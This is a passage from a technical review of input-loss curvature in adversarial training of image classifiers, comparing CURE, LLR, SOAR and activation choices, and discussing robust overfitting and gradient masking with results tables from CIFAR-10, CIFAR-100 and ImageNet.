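Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger. Here the trigger is the pattern that the training attack adds. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a curved loss, because a network that recognizes the attack pattern can have a low loss at the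 FGSM point and a high loss nearby. But the second paper measures shared features at only three stages of training, which is too few to show whether the network starts forgetting them before the loss stops being linear.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset to how strongly the input gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. It replaces the FGSM step with one based on another norm, so that pixels with small gradients change less. On CIFAR-10, this reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1.42 times the compute of FGSM training. When the same recipe used an ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed.

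### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, the network keeps becoming more robust on its training images, but its robust test accuracy starts to fall, usually after the first cut in the learning rate. GradAlign doesn't prevent this slower decline, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat the two as separate problems.

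Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, found that input curvature rises here too. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured curvature as the sum of the absolute values of the top 20 eigenvalues of the input Hessian. In a ReLU network with ten classes, this sum includes every nonzero eigenvalue but leaves out the changes in gradient at the kinks between linear regions. They therefore also measured gradient alignment and the curvature of similar softplus networks, and all three measures showed the same trend. Gradient alignment doesn't depend on the scale of the loss, so the rise is not just the result of every derivative growing by the same factor.

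Their explanation starts from the weight update. Let gᵢ be the input gradient at pixel i and δᵢ the change that the attack makes there. The adversarial loss contains the term gᵢδᵢ. A gradient descent step on this term, with learning rate α, changes gᵢ by about

−α δᵢ ‖∂gᵢ/∂θ‖².

The gradient shrinks if gᵢ and δᵢ have the same sign and grows if they have opposite signs, which means the attack has moved the pixel the wrong way. The same argument applies to each second derivative and the product δᵢδⱼ. FGSM always matches the signs of the gradient at the image, so any mismatched signs are in the second-derivative terms.

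Higher curvature makes the training attack less effective, and a less effective attack does less to limit the gradients and the curvature, so both can then grow further. Li and Spratling measured the attack's effectiveness as the rise in loss it caused divided by the rise caused by 50-step PGD. This ratio fell steadily throughout training.

They also tested separately whether weaker adversarial examples raise curvature and whether higher curvature weakens attacks. For the first test, they trained a robust network for one epoch on examples they had deliberately weakened, either by shrinking the perturbations or by reversing the sign of some pixel changes. The weaker the examples, the higher the curvature afterwards. For the second, they changed a network's curvature by adding random noise to its weights. Attacks became less effective as curvature rose, and FGSM lost more effectiveness than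 PGD with ten steps. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because noise in the weights changes more than curvature.

Curvature is only part of their explanation. They attribute robust overfitting itself to minimizing the clean loss, which is part of the adversarial loss. When they subtracted a share of the clean loss during training, the gap between the adversarial losses on training and test images narrowed, and subtracting a larger share narrowed it further.

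Their remedy, AdvLC, penalizes the differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. It counts only the largest tenth of these differences in each batch, to limit the loss of clean accuracy. The table compares it with other penalties on a smaller ResNet, using AutoAttack. The Consistency method makes the network respond similarly to attacks on different augmented copies of an image.

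| Training on CIFAR-10 | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.50% | 40.42% | 0.117 |
| PGD and GradAlign | 45.01% | 38.96% | 0.063 |
| PGD and CURE | 46.24% | 42.38% | 0.020 |
| PGD and AdvLC | 48.73% | 45.11% | 0.033 |
| PGD and Consistency | 48.11% | 47.66% | 0.026 |

AdvLC reduced the fall in robust accuracy from 6.1 to 3.6 points and added only about 3% to the training time, but it lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 83.40% to 81.16%. With N-FGSM, it reached a best robust accuracy of 47.07%, slightly above plain PGD training, and took about a sixth of the time per batch.

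The same results show that low curvature is not enough to stop robust overfitting. GradAlign nearly halved the curvature, but robust accuracy fell by 6.1 points. CURE had the lowest curvature in the table and still lost 3.9 points, while Consistency lost only 0.5. AdvLC also penalizes any change in the logits, linear or not, so its success can't be credited to lower curvature alone. Curvature with respect to the weights also rises during robust overfitting, according to *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021).

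Even after robust overfitting, the PGD network's final curvature is 0.117, about 1/150 of the 17.22 for a normally trained network.

### How strong the training attack has to be

Qin and colleagues found that the loss becomes more linear as the number of PGD steps used in training increases. The number of steps needed depends on the perturbation budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, two-step training reached 48.43% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. At 16/255, it averaged 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, because catastrophic overfitting also occurred there. Adding GradAlign raised this average to 29.80%. One step can be enough for small budgets. For example, plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 4/255.

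For a given curvature, the error of the linear approximation quadruples when the budget doubles, which helps explain this dependence. Adversarial training keeps curvature low only while its attack finds nearly the worst point within the budget. An attack that finds such a point early in training may not find one later. The steady decline that Li and Spratling measured also affected training with ten-step PGD.

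## Can penalising input curvature replace adversarial training?

Adversarially trained networks are robust and have low input curvature, but the low curvature may be a by-product of whatever makes them robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lowered the curvature directly, without training on attacked images. If lower curvature alone makes a network robust, the fall in curvature during adversarial training is more than a by-product. This conclusion holds only if the penalty changes nothing else that affects robustness, such as the size of the input gradient.

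### From eigenvalues to a gradient difference

Their penalty, CURE (short for curvature regularization), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, estimated as before with random vectors z and finite differences:

Σᵢ λᵢ² = E‖Hz‖² ≈ (1/h²) · E‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Averaging over many random directions would be slow, because each one needs its own backward pass, and most of them would miss the few directions with large eigenvalues. The input gradient tends to point along high curvature, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction per image, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

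z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

The sign suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but the gradient itself gave almost identical results. With one direction there is nothing left to average, and the factor 1/h² can go into the penalty's weight ρ. The training loss becomes

ℓ(x) + ρ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The point x + hz is an FGSM example with a small budget. FGSM training lowers the loss at such a point, while CURE makes the gradient there match the gradient at the image. This guards against catastrophic overfitting, at least within the step h, because if the loss rises and then falls back along the step, the slope changes sign and the penalty is large, even if the loss at the end is low.

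Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with ρ = 4 for a ResNet-18 and ρ = 8 for the larger WideResNet-28x10. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and kept it there. The penalty is roughly ρh²‖Hz‖², so raising h also raised the weight on squared curvature, from 0 to 9 for the ResNet-18.

### How robust CURE networks are

The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained from scratch.

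| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28x10 | Normal | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE recovered 83% of the gain from adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 12 grey levels, it reached 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with 33% for adversarial training. During fine-tuning, the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian fell as robust accuracy rose, even though the penalty covers only one direction per image.

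High accuracy under PGD could also come from gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first gave PGD more steps. The WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1% with 40 or 100 steps, compared with 41.4% with 20. They then used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network. If the gradients were masked, SPSA should lower accuracy more than PGD does, but accuracy under SPSA was higher, at 44.5%. The two attacks also reached similar losses on all but a few images in a batch of 1,000.

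A later re-evaluation supports this. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on published defences. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Of the 49 networks tested, 8 scored more than 30 points below their published robust accuracy. The two CURE networks lost under 3 points each, falling to 38.50% and 33.70%, and the random search alone was much weaker against them than the gradient-based attacks. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues also lost 3 points but kept 44.04%, so CURE does make networks robust, though less robust than adversarial training does.

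Other networks have since beaten CURE by much more. RobustBench, a public benchmark, rates CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255. The highest robust accuracy in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker of this benchmark, is 71.1%, for a WideResNet-70-16. The tracker lists only three networks, so the record may be higher. A WideResNet-70-16 is far larger than the networks Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, so the 33-point lead over CURE is not due to the training method alone.

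### Lower curvature without a smaller gradient

CURE's penalty falls when the loss gradients at an input and at a nearby point become more alike, but also when both gradients shrink. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, CURE lowered the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.9 and the normalized curvature C, which is the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm, from 271 to 116. Because both fell, we can't tell from CURE which change made the network robust.

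Their own low-curvature networks come closer to separating them. Srinivas and colleagues limit the curvature of each layer instead of measuring it at each image. For a chain of functions of one variable, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁, the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = Σᵢ (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ fⱼ′,

with each derivative taken at that layer's input. A layer adds to the total its own normalized curvature times the slopes of the layers before it. Srinivas and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for layers with many units. To keep the curvature of the whole network low, it is therefore enough to use activations that bend little and linear layers that do not stretch their inputs much.

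For the activations they use a centered softplus,

s(u) = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(βu))/2),

which approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line u/2 as β goes to zero. Training can adjust β in each layer but pays a penalty for large values. Every convolution and fully connected layer has its weights divided by its largest stretch factor, and a further penalty limits how much the batch normalization layers stretch. None of this requires attacked images or second derivatives.

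The table compares results on CIFAR-100 test images. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. All the networks have clean accuracy between 76% and 78%.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | C | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
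| Gradient norm penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network has almost the same C as the adversarially trained one, but at a budget of 0.1 it recovers only 8% of the gain in robust accuracy. Its gradients are slightly larger than those of the normal network. The gradient penalty alone recovers 87%, the same as CURE. These results are strong evidence that lowering the Hessian at the image is not enough by itself.

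The effect was smaller than the robustness theorem implies. When curvature dominates, cutting it fivefold should roughly double the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Accuracy at a budget of 0.1 should then rise to about 60%, the normal network's accuracy at 0.05, but it rose only to 39.7%. This is most likely because the normal network's very high average curvature comes from a few images, or from sharp bends too narrow to matter over the whole step.

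Curvature still matters once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature layers to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This fits the quadratic approximation, in which the curvature term grows faster with the budget than the gradient term.

However, these budgets are very small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by less than one grey level. The adversarial training was also weak, with three PGD steps and a budget of 0.1. Near-parity at such budgets is weak evidence of near-parity at 8/255 per value, where the perturbation can be almost nine times as long.

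Srinivas and colleagues also tried two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, a targeted version of PGD and a random search. Under the targeted attack, accuracy was 52.5% with the combined penalties, 55.2% with adversarial training, and 60.8% with CURE plus a gradient penalty. Penalties can therefore beat a weak form of adversarial training, although CURE plus a gradient penalty had the lowest clean accuracy, 74.2%, compared with 75.5% for adversarial training. CURE took about 500 seconds per epoch, as long as the three-step adversarial training, while the low-curvature network with a gradient penalty took 350 and normal training 100.

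### Activations that bend less

Using only the centered softplus, without the limits on the other layers, lowered C to 57, further than all the changes together. Could one then get a robust network by simply choosing the right activation? For a network with one hidden layer and a single logit, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), differentiating twice with respect to the image gives the formula of Singla and colleagues:

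∇ₓ²f = W₁ᵀ diag( σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With one hidden unit, incoming weights u and an outgoing weight w, the only nonzero eigenvalue is wσ″‖u‖².

Rescaling the weights can cancel a change in σ″. The softplus with sharpness α is σ_α(t) = ln(1 + exp(αt))/α, which equals σ₁(αt)/α. A network with sharpness α therefore computes the same function as one with sharpness 1 whose incoming weights are multiplied by α and whose outgoing weights are divided by α. The same holds for Swish, t/(1 + exp(−αt)), and the rescaling works layer by layer in deeper networks. A less curved activation thus does not restrict what the network can compute. It can lower input curvature only because training starts from weights of a certain size and does not fully compensate for the change in activation.

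Some of the difference remains in practice. Singla and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several activations. The top eigenvalue of the input Hessian was larger in networks whose activations had more curvature. The next table lists the smooth activations from most to least curved, with ReLU as a baseline. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and 5 restarts at 8/255, and the best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images.

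| Activation | Robust training accuracy at the end | Robust test accuracy at the end | Robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU (Swish with α = 1) | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Less curved activations reduce the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU, but mainly because the network fits the training images less well. At the best checkpoint, SiLU is the least robust of the five activations. On CIFAR-100, SiLU has 24.29% robust accuracy at the end of training, against 18.81% for ReLU, but with early stopping ReLU reaches 25.91% and SiLU 25.82%. Low activation curvature therefore reduces robust overfitting, but early stopping does about as well.

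In March 2026, Yu and colleagues looked for the best amount of curvature in the activation function. They used three families of smooth activations with adjustable sharpness, including the softplus and Swish families above, and varied the peak of the second derivative widely. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak was between about 4 and 10, and fell when it was lower or higher. This held for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, and for three methods of adversarial training. Below a peak of 15, the curves of robust accuracy against the peak were nearly the same for all three families.

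With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a Swish with a peak of 7 reached 54.79%, compared with 48.08% for the ordinary Swish, which has a peak of 0.5, and 51.37% for ReLU. This also helps explain why the least curved activations did not perform best in the 2021 experiments, where every smooth activation had a peak of 2 or less. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the difference of almost 7 points between the two Swish versions is probably too large to be noise.

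Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that too little curvature makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can express. But the two Swish networks can express the same functions, so the 7-point difference must come from how training proceeds. The range of 4 to 10 may therefore depend on the usual initial weights, weight decay and batch normalization. For peaks above 10, they blame sharper minima, but they measured the Hessian with respect to the weights, in normally trained networks. Their results show that the least curved activation is not the best. Whether the most robust networks also have more input curvature remains untested.

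### Penalizing the worst departure from linearity

CURE checks the gradient at one point near the image, and the low-curvature networks limit second derivatives. Qin and colleagues instead penalize the largest departure from linearity anywhere within the budget, the local linearity error γ(ε, x). The change in loss at any allowed δ is the linear prediction plus an error of at most γ, so

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

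Their method, local linearity regularization (LLR), lowers both terms on the right. Each training step works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, returning to the allowed region after each. Call the result δ*.
3. Update the weights to lower the clean loss plus a·|ℓ(x + δ*) − ℓ(x) − δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)| plus b·|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, where a and b are fixed weights.

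The bound contains the linear prediction for every δ, but training penalizes that prediction only at δ*, the point where linearity fails most. The prediction is largest at the FGSM point, which may differ from δ*.

Low γ also limits the slope, though. Qin and colleagues show that for cross-entropy

|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p),

where p is the probability of the correct class, if the Gauss-Newton term describes the curvature accurately over the budget. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the linear prediction can change the loss by at most 0.33. The softmax bends the loss wherever the probabilities change, so the loss can be very straight only if it is also fairly flat. This is another reason why a strong penalty on the curvature of the loss can't leave the gradient alone.

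Qin and colleagues retrained several earlier methods to compare them with LLR on CIFAR-10, all with a WideResNet-28-8, softplus activations and a perturbation limit of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. The untargeted attack raises whichever wrong logit is currently highest, while the multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn. Both use 20 random starts.

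| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR without the gradient term | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the untargeted attack, but under the stronger attack it drops 5 points and falls below LLR, which drops 2. Even without the gradient term, LLR scores slightly higher than adversarial training. With a deeper WideResNet-40-8, LLR reached 52.81%. Croce and Hein evaluated 49 networks with AutoAttack, and this was the only one that did not score below its published figure (it scored 52.84%).

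The ImageNet results are more mixed. With a ResNet-152 and a budget of 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Without the gradient term, LLR's robust accuracy fell to 41.3%, so most of its lead depends on penalizing the slope too. These figures come from 1,000 images and the untargeted attack only, because targeting each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, LLR kept 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

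Training the ImageNet network against perturbations of 4/255 took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores with LLR, and 36 hours with adversarial training. LLR was faster because it used 2 inner steps instead of 30. Adversarial training may not have needed 30 steps, since going from 4 to 16 improved it by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The best LLR networks on CIFAR-10 used 10 or 15 steps, so LLR saves little or no time there. Its advantage is clearest when both methods use only two steps. In that setting, LLR without the gradient term reached 44.50% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, while adversarial training reached 0%. With one step, LLR reached only 1.6%.

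LLR is also the penalty most like adversarial training. Where the loss at δ* lies above the linear prediction, lowering the penalty directly lowers the loss at an attacked image. Unlike adversarial training, LLR also penalizes a loss that falls below the prediction, so bending the loss back down no longer improves the objective. Its success therefore shows that a penalty can replace the usual objective, but not that training can skip the search for bad points within the budget.

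### What could explain the remaining gap

Part of CURE's shortfall came from its tuning, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected. Qin and colleagues retrained it and reached 45.43% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 37.57% for the published network. They credit such improvements largely to a better learning rate schedule. The retrained CURE recovers 93% of the gain that adversarial training achieves with the same network and activation, and 91% of the gain it achieves with the deeper network.

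Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also guessed that adversarial training has higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses. CURE compares two gradients along one direction, at one distance, so the loss can still steepen elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this happen with a gradient penalty on ImageNet. LLR searches the whole budget and does not fall short of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which makes this explanation more plausible. However, LLR also differs from CURE in other ways.

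Too little reduction in curvature is a less likely cause. In Li and Spratling's experiments, adding CURE to PGD training lowered curvature further without raising the best robust accuracy. The low-curvature networks with a gradient penalty had less than half the C of the adversarially trained network but were still slightly less robust.

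## When does low input curvature not mean robustness?

In 2018, Yao and colleagues found no relationship between input curvature and robustness. They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with eight batch sizes, each time to a training loss of 0.001 or lower, and attacked the trained networks with FGSM. The table gives their figures for test images.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Gradient norm | Top input eigenvalue | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.02 |
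| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 77.68% | 20.41 | 200.7 | 30.38% |
| 32 | 76.77% | 23.55 | 234.5 | 31.23% |
| 64 | 77.32% | 21.47 | 195.0 | 32.59% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 13.98 | 128.1 | 25.20% |
| 256 | 78.54% | 14.08 | 132.4 | 19.99% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 10.42 | 100.0 | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 78.50% | 13.33 | 146.9 | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 77.31% | 18.08 | 240.2 | 3.77% |

The network trained with batches of 512 has the lowest curvature and the smallest gradient, but it is far less robust than the network trained with batches of 32, whose curvature and gradient are both more than twice as large. The networks trained with batches of 32 and 2,048 have almost the same curvature, but their accuracies under attack are 31% and 4%. Over all eight networks, the rank correlation between the top eigenvalue and accuracy under attack is only 0.10. For the gradient norm it is 0.69, so networks with larger gradients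 tended to be more robust, although eight networks are too few to rule out chance.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In a deeper CIFAR-10 network, as the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048, the top eigenvalue fell from 704 to 260 and accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 16%. On MNIST, the eigenvalue stayed between 0.39 and 0.52 across six batch sizes, while accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2 dropped from 53% to 19%. Yao and colleagues suggest that large batches produce less stable decision boundaries, but they did not test this.

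### Problems with the attack and the average

The comparison uses only FGSM, which can miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 is about 5 grey levels. At 4 grey levels, PGD fooled the normally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on nearly every image, while FGSM often failed. The small-batch networks classified about 30% of images correctly under FGSM, but PGD could have fooled them on many of these. Since FGSM tends to fail where the gradient changes direction quickly, high curvature can make a network look robust, which would hide a real link between low curvature and robustness.

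Yao and colleagues say that a ten-step version of FGSM made no difference, but they don't give its results for the batch-size networks. Where they report both attacks, the results differ. On another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 15.25% under FGSM and 4.46% under the ten-step attack. On MNIST, it was 60.37% under FGSM and 77.27% under the ten-step attack. Ten steps should not do that much worse than one, so the ten-step attack was probably not strong. But FGSM's weakness can't fully explain the results, because the network with the highest curvature, trained with batches of 2,048, is also the one that FGSM fooled almost every time.

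The averages are also hard to interpret, because misclassified images may dominate them. The average top eigenvalue was between 1.4 and 5.2 on the training images, all of which the networks classified correctly, but between 100 and 240 on the test images. If the correctly classified test images resembled the training images, nearly all of the test average would come from the 20-odd percent of images that the network already gets wrong, which have no robustness to lose. An average over only the correctly classified images would be more informative, but Yao and colleagues don't report one.

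### Confidence changes curvature without changing the distance

Another possible cause is the scale of the logits. A logistic classifier with a single logit k·wᵀx, where w has length 1, has its decision boundary at wᵀx = 0. A correctly classified image with wᵀx = 1 is therefore at distance 1 from the boundary for every positive k. If p = 1/(1 + exp(−k)) is the probability of the correct class, the input gradient has norm k(1 − p) and the only nonzero eigenvalue of the input Hessian is k²p(1 − p).

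| k | p | Gradient norm | Top eigenvalue | Loss at the boundary, quadratic estimate | Loss at the boundary, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.003 | 0.69 |

All three classifiers assign the same label to any given image, so they are equally robust. But the top eigenvalue doubles from the first classifier to the second, then falls by a factor of more than 90 in the third. It peaks at about 0.44, near k = 2.4, so a lower eigenvalue can mean that a classifier is either less confident or more confident.

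Other measures of curvature don't solve the problem. The normalized curvature C is kp here, or 0.73, 1.76 and 10.0, so it is highest for the most confident classifier, where the eigenvalue is lowest. A finite difference over the whole distance to the boundary gives the same order as C, with values of 0.23, 0.76 and 5.0. Yet the distance is the same for all three classifiers, since it equals the logit divided by its slope, k/k = 1.

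The eight networks of Yao and colleagues reached similar losses on the training images, but they may well differ in confidence on the test images. These differences would make the eigenvalues vary between networks without affecting robustness. This is a guess, because Yao and colleagues report no logits, and it would explain only why curvature predicts robustness poorly, not why the large-batch networks are easier to fool.

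### Can both studies be right?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose curvature profiles fell sharply after adversarial fine-tuning, worked differently in almost every respect.

| | Yao and colleagues | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature | Second derivative at the image | Change in the gradient over a finite step |
| What varied | Batch size in normal training | Adversarial fine-tuning |
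| Range of the top eigenvalue | A factor of 2.4 | A factor of roughly 50 to 100, read from plots |
| Attack | FGSM | FGSM, DeepFool and PGD with up to 20 steps |
| Averaging | Top eigenvalue over the test images | Sorted eigenvalues over 100 test images |

Measuring curvature at a point instead of over a finite step could matter a great deal, as the logistic example shows. In a ReLU network, the exact Hessian also leaves out every kink. But pointwise measurement is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used power iteration along paths between trained networks and still found that the top eigenvalue rose and fell with the adversarial loss. Li and Spratling saw the same trend in pointwise eigenvalues and in gradient alignment during adversarial training. Neither group measured the batch-size networks over a finite step, which would be the direct test.

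The best evidence concerns the choice of what to vary. Adversarial fine-tuning makes a network less sensitive to its input pixels in general, so it can lower both the gradient and the curvature. Srinivas and colleagues tested networks whose curvature fell with little change in the gradient. These networks gained only 2 points of robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.1. An even clearer case in the same comparison is a ResNet-18 with softplus activations and weight decay. Its Hessian norm on CIFAR-100 test images was 1,053, compared with 6,062 for the normal network, while its gradient norm was nearly unchanged, at 18.1 compared with 19.7. Its accuracy under PGD was 38.0%, against 37.6% for the normal network, at a budget of 0.1, and 16.2% against 16.1% at 0.2.

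If cutting the Hessian norm almost sixfold hardly affects robustness, there is little reason to expect a detectable effect from a 2.4-fold difference between batch sizes, since batch size also changes much else. The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doesn't predict such an effect, because it compares classifiers with the same gradient and the same gap between the loss and the threshold.

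The effects of the attack and the averaging remain largely untested. Running PGD or AutoAttack on the eight networks would settle the question about the attack, preferably with a perturbation budget small enough that a normally trained network keeps some accuracy. A mean over 100 images is imprecise, but sampling error is unlikely to produce a 50-fold fall. A more serious worry is that misclassified images dominate the average in the other study.

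So the two results are compatible. A very large fall in curvature, together with a fall in the gradient, usually accompanies robustness, but modest differences in pointwise curvature between normally trained networks are weak evidence of how robust they are.

### How a flat loss misleads an attack

In the logistic example with k = 10, the gradient is tiny but its sign is still correct, and FGSM uses only the sign. For larger k, rounding can make the computed gradient zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens once k exceeds about 17. A program that then subtracts the label from p gets a gradient of exactly zero. FGSM and PGD don't move from their starting points, and the classifier looks both perfectly flat and perfectly robust. This is called gradient masking, and it confounds research on curvature because large logits can produce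 both low measured curvature and high accuracy under PGD. The two measurements then agree even though both are wrong.

Defensive distillation was a real defence of this kind. It divides the logits by a temperature T during training but not at test time, and the network learns larger logits to compensate. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that the logits had a mean L1 norm of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled with T = 100. At that larger scale, the gradients vanished. Rescaling the logits before the softmax restored the gradients, and the distilled network was no more secure than the ordinary one.

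*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a similar CIFAR-10 defence, for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD was ineffective against it until the attacker divided the logits by a constant. This division doesn't change any predictions, so the extra adversarial examples PGD then found must have existed already.

### A curvature penalty that caused masking

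A curvature penalty can itself push a network into this state. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) derived a training penalty from the second-order expansion of the adversarial loss, using both the input gradient and the input Hessian. When they evaluated this penalty at the clean image, the networks became nearly 100% confident and the penalty stopped working.

The quadratic estimates in the logistic table show why. At k = 10, the estimate of the loss at the boundary is 0.003, although the actual loss is still 0.69. Training can therefore bring this objective close to zero by enlarging the logits, without moving the decision boundary. Once the gradient and the Hessian have vanished, the penalty no longer changes the weights.

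Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by computing the penalty at a point where the model is less confident. They reached that point with a random start and one gradient step within half the budget, then used the other half in the penalty. The next table compares the result with adversarial training, both using a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training |
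| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 42.86% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 54.69% | 42.17% |
| SimBA, without gradients | 68.57% | 47.27% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| Square, a random search without gradients | 35.94% | 47.84% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation | 20.22% | 39.68% |
| AutoAttack's targeted PGD on logit differences | 18.25% | 38.99% |

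SOAR leads by 13 points under PGD with 20 steps and trails by almost 21 under the attack in the last row. Ma and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted to attacks that use cross-entropy, that it may partly mask its gradients, or that the quadratic approximation may still be poor at this budget. They add that masking can't be the only source of robustness, because accuracy does not fall to zero under attacks that don't use gradients. This argument is reasonable, since a normally trained ResNet-10 kept 0.14% accuracy under PGD. But a random search that beats PGD on cross-entropy by 17 points is strong evidence of some masking. SOAR's remaining robustness is less than half of what adversarial training provides.

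### Checks that expose masking

Running the same attack for more steps would not have revealed the problem with SOAR. SimBA did not reveal it either, and SOAR kept at least 79% accuracy on adversarial examples made on a separately trained, undefended network. However, similar checks on CURE, another curvature penalty, had led to a conclusion that AutoAttack later confirmed.

Changing the attacker's loss is more reliable. FAB follows gradients of the differences between logits, and according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), its output provably stays the same when every logit is multiplied by a positive constant. AutoAttack's other loss is also unaffected by this scaling, because it divides one difference between logits by another. An earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner uses a plain difference in its loss, so extreme scaling could still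 mask the gradient.

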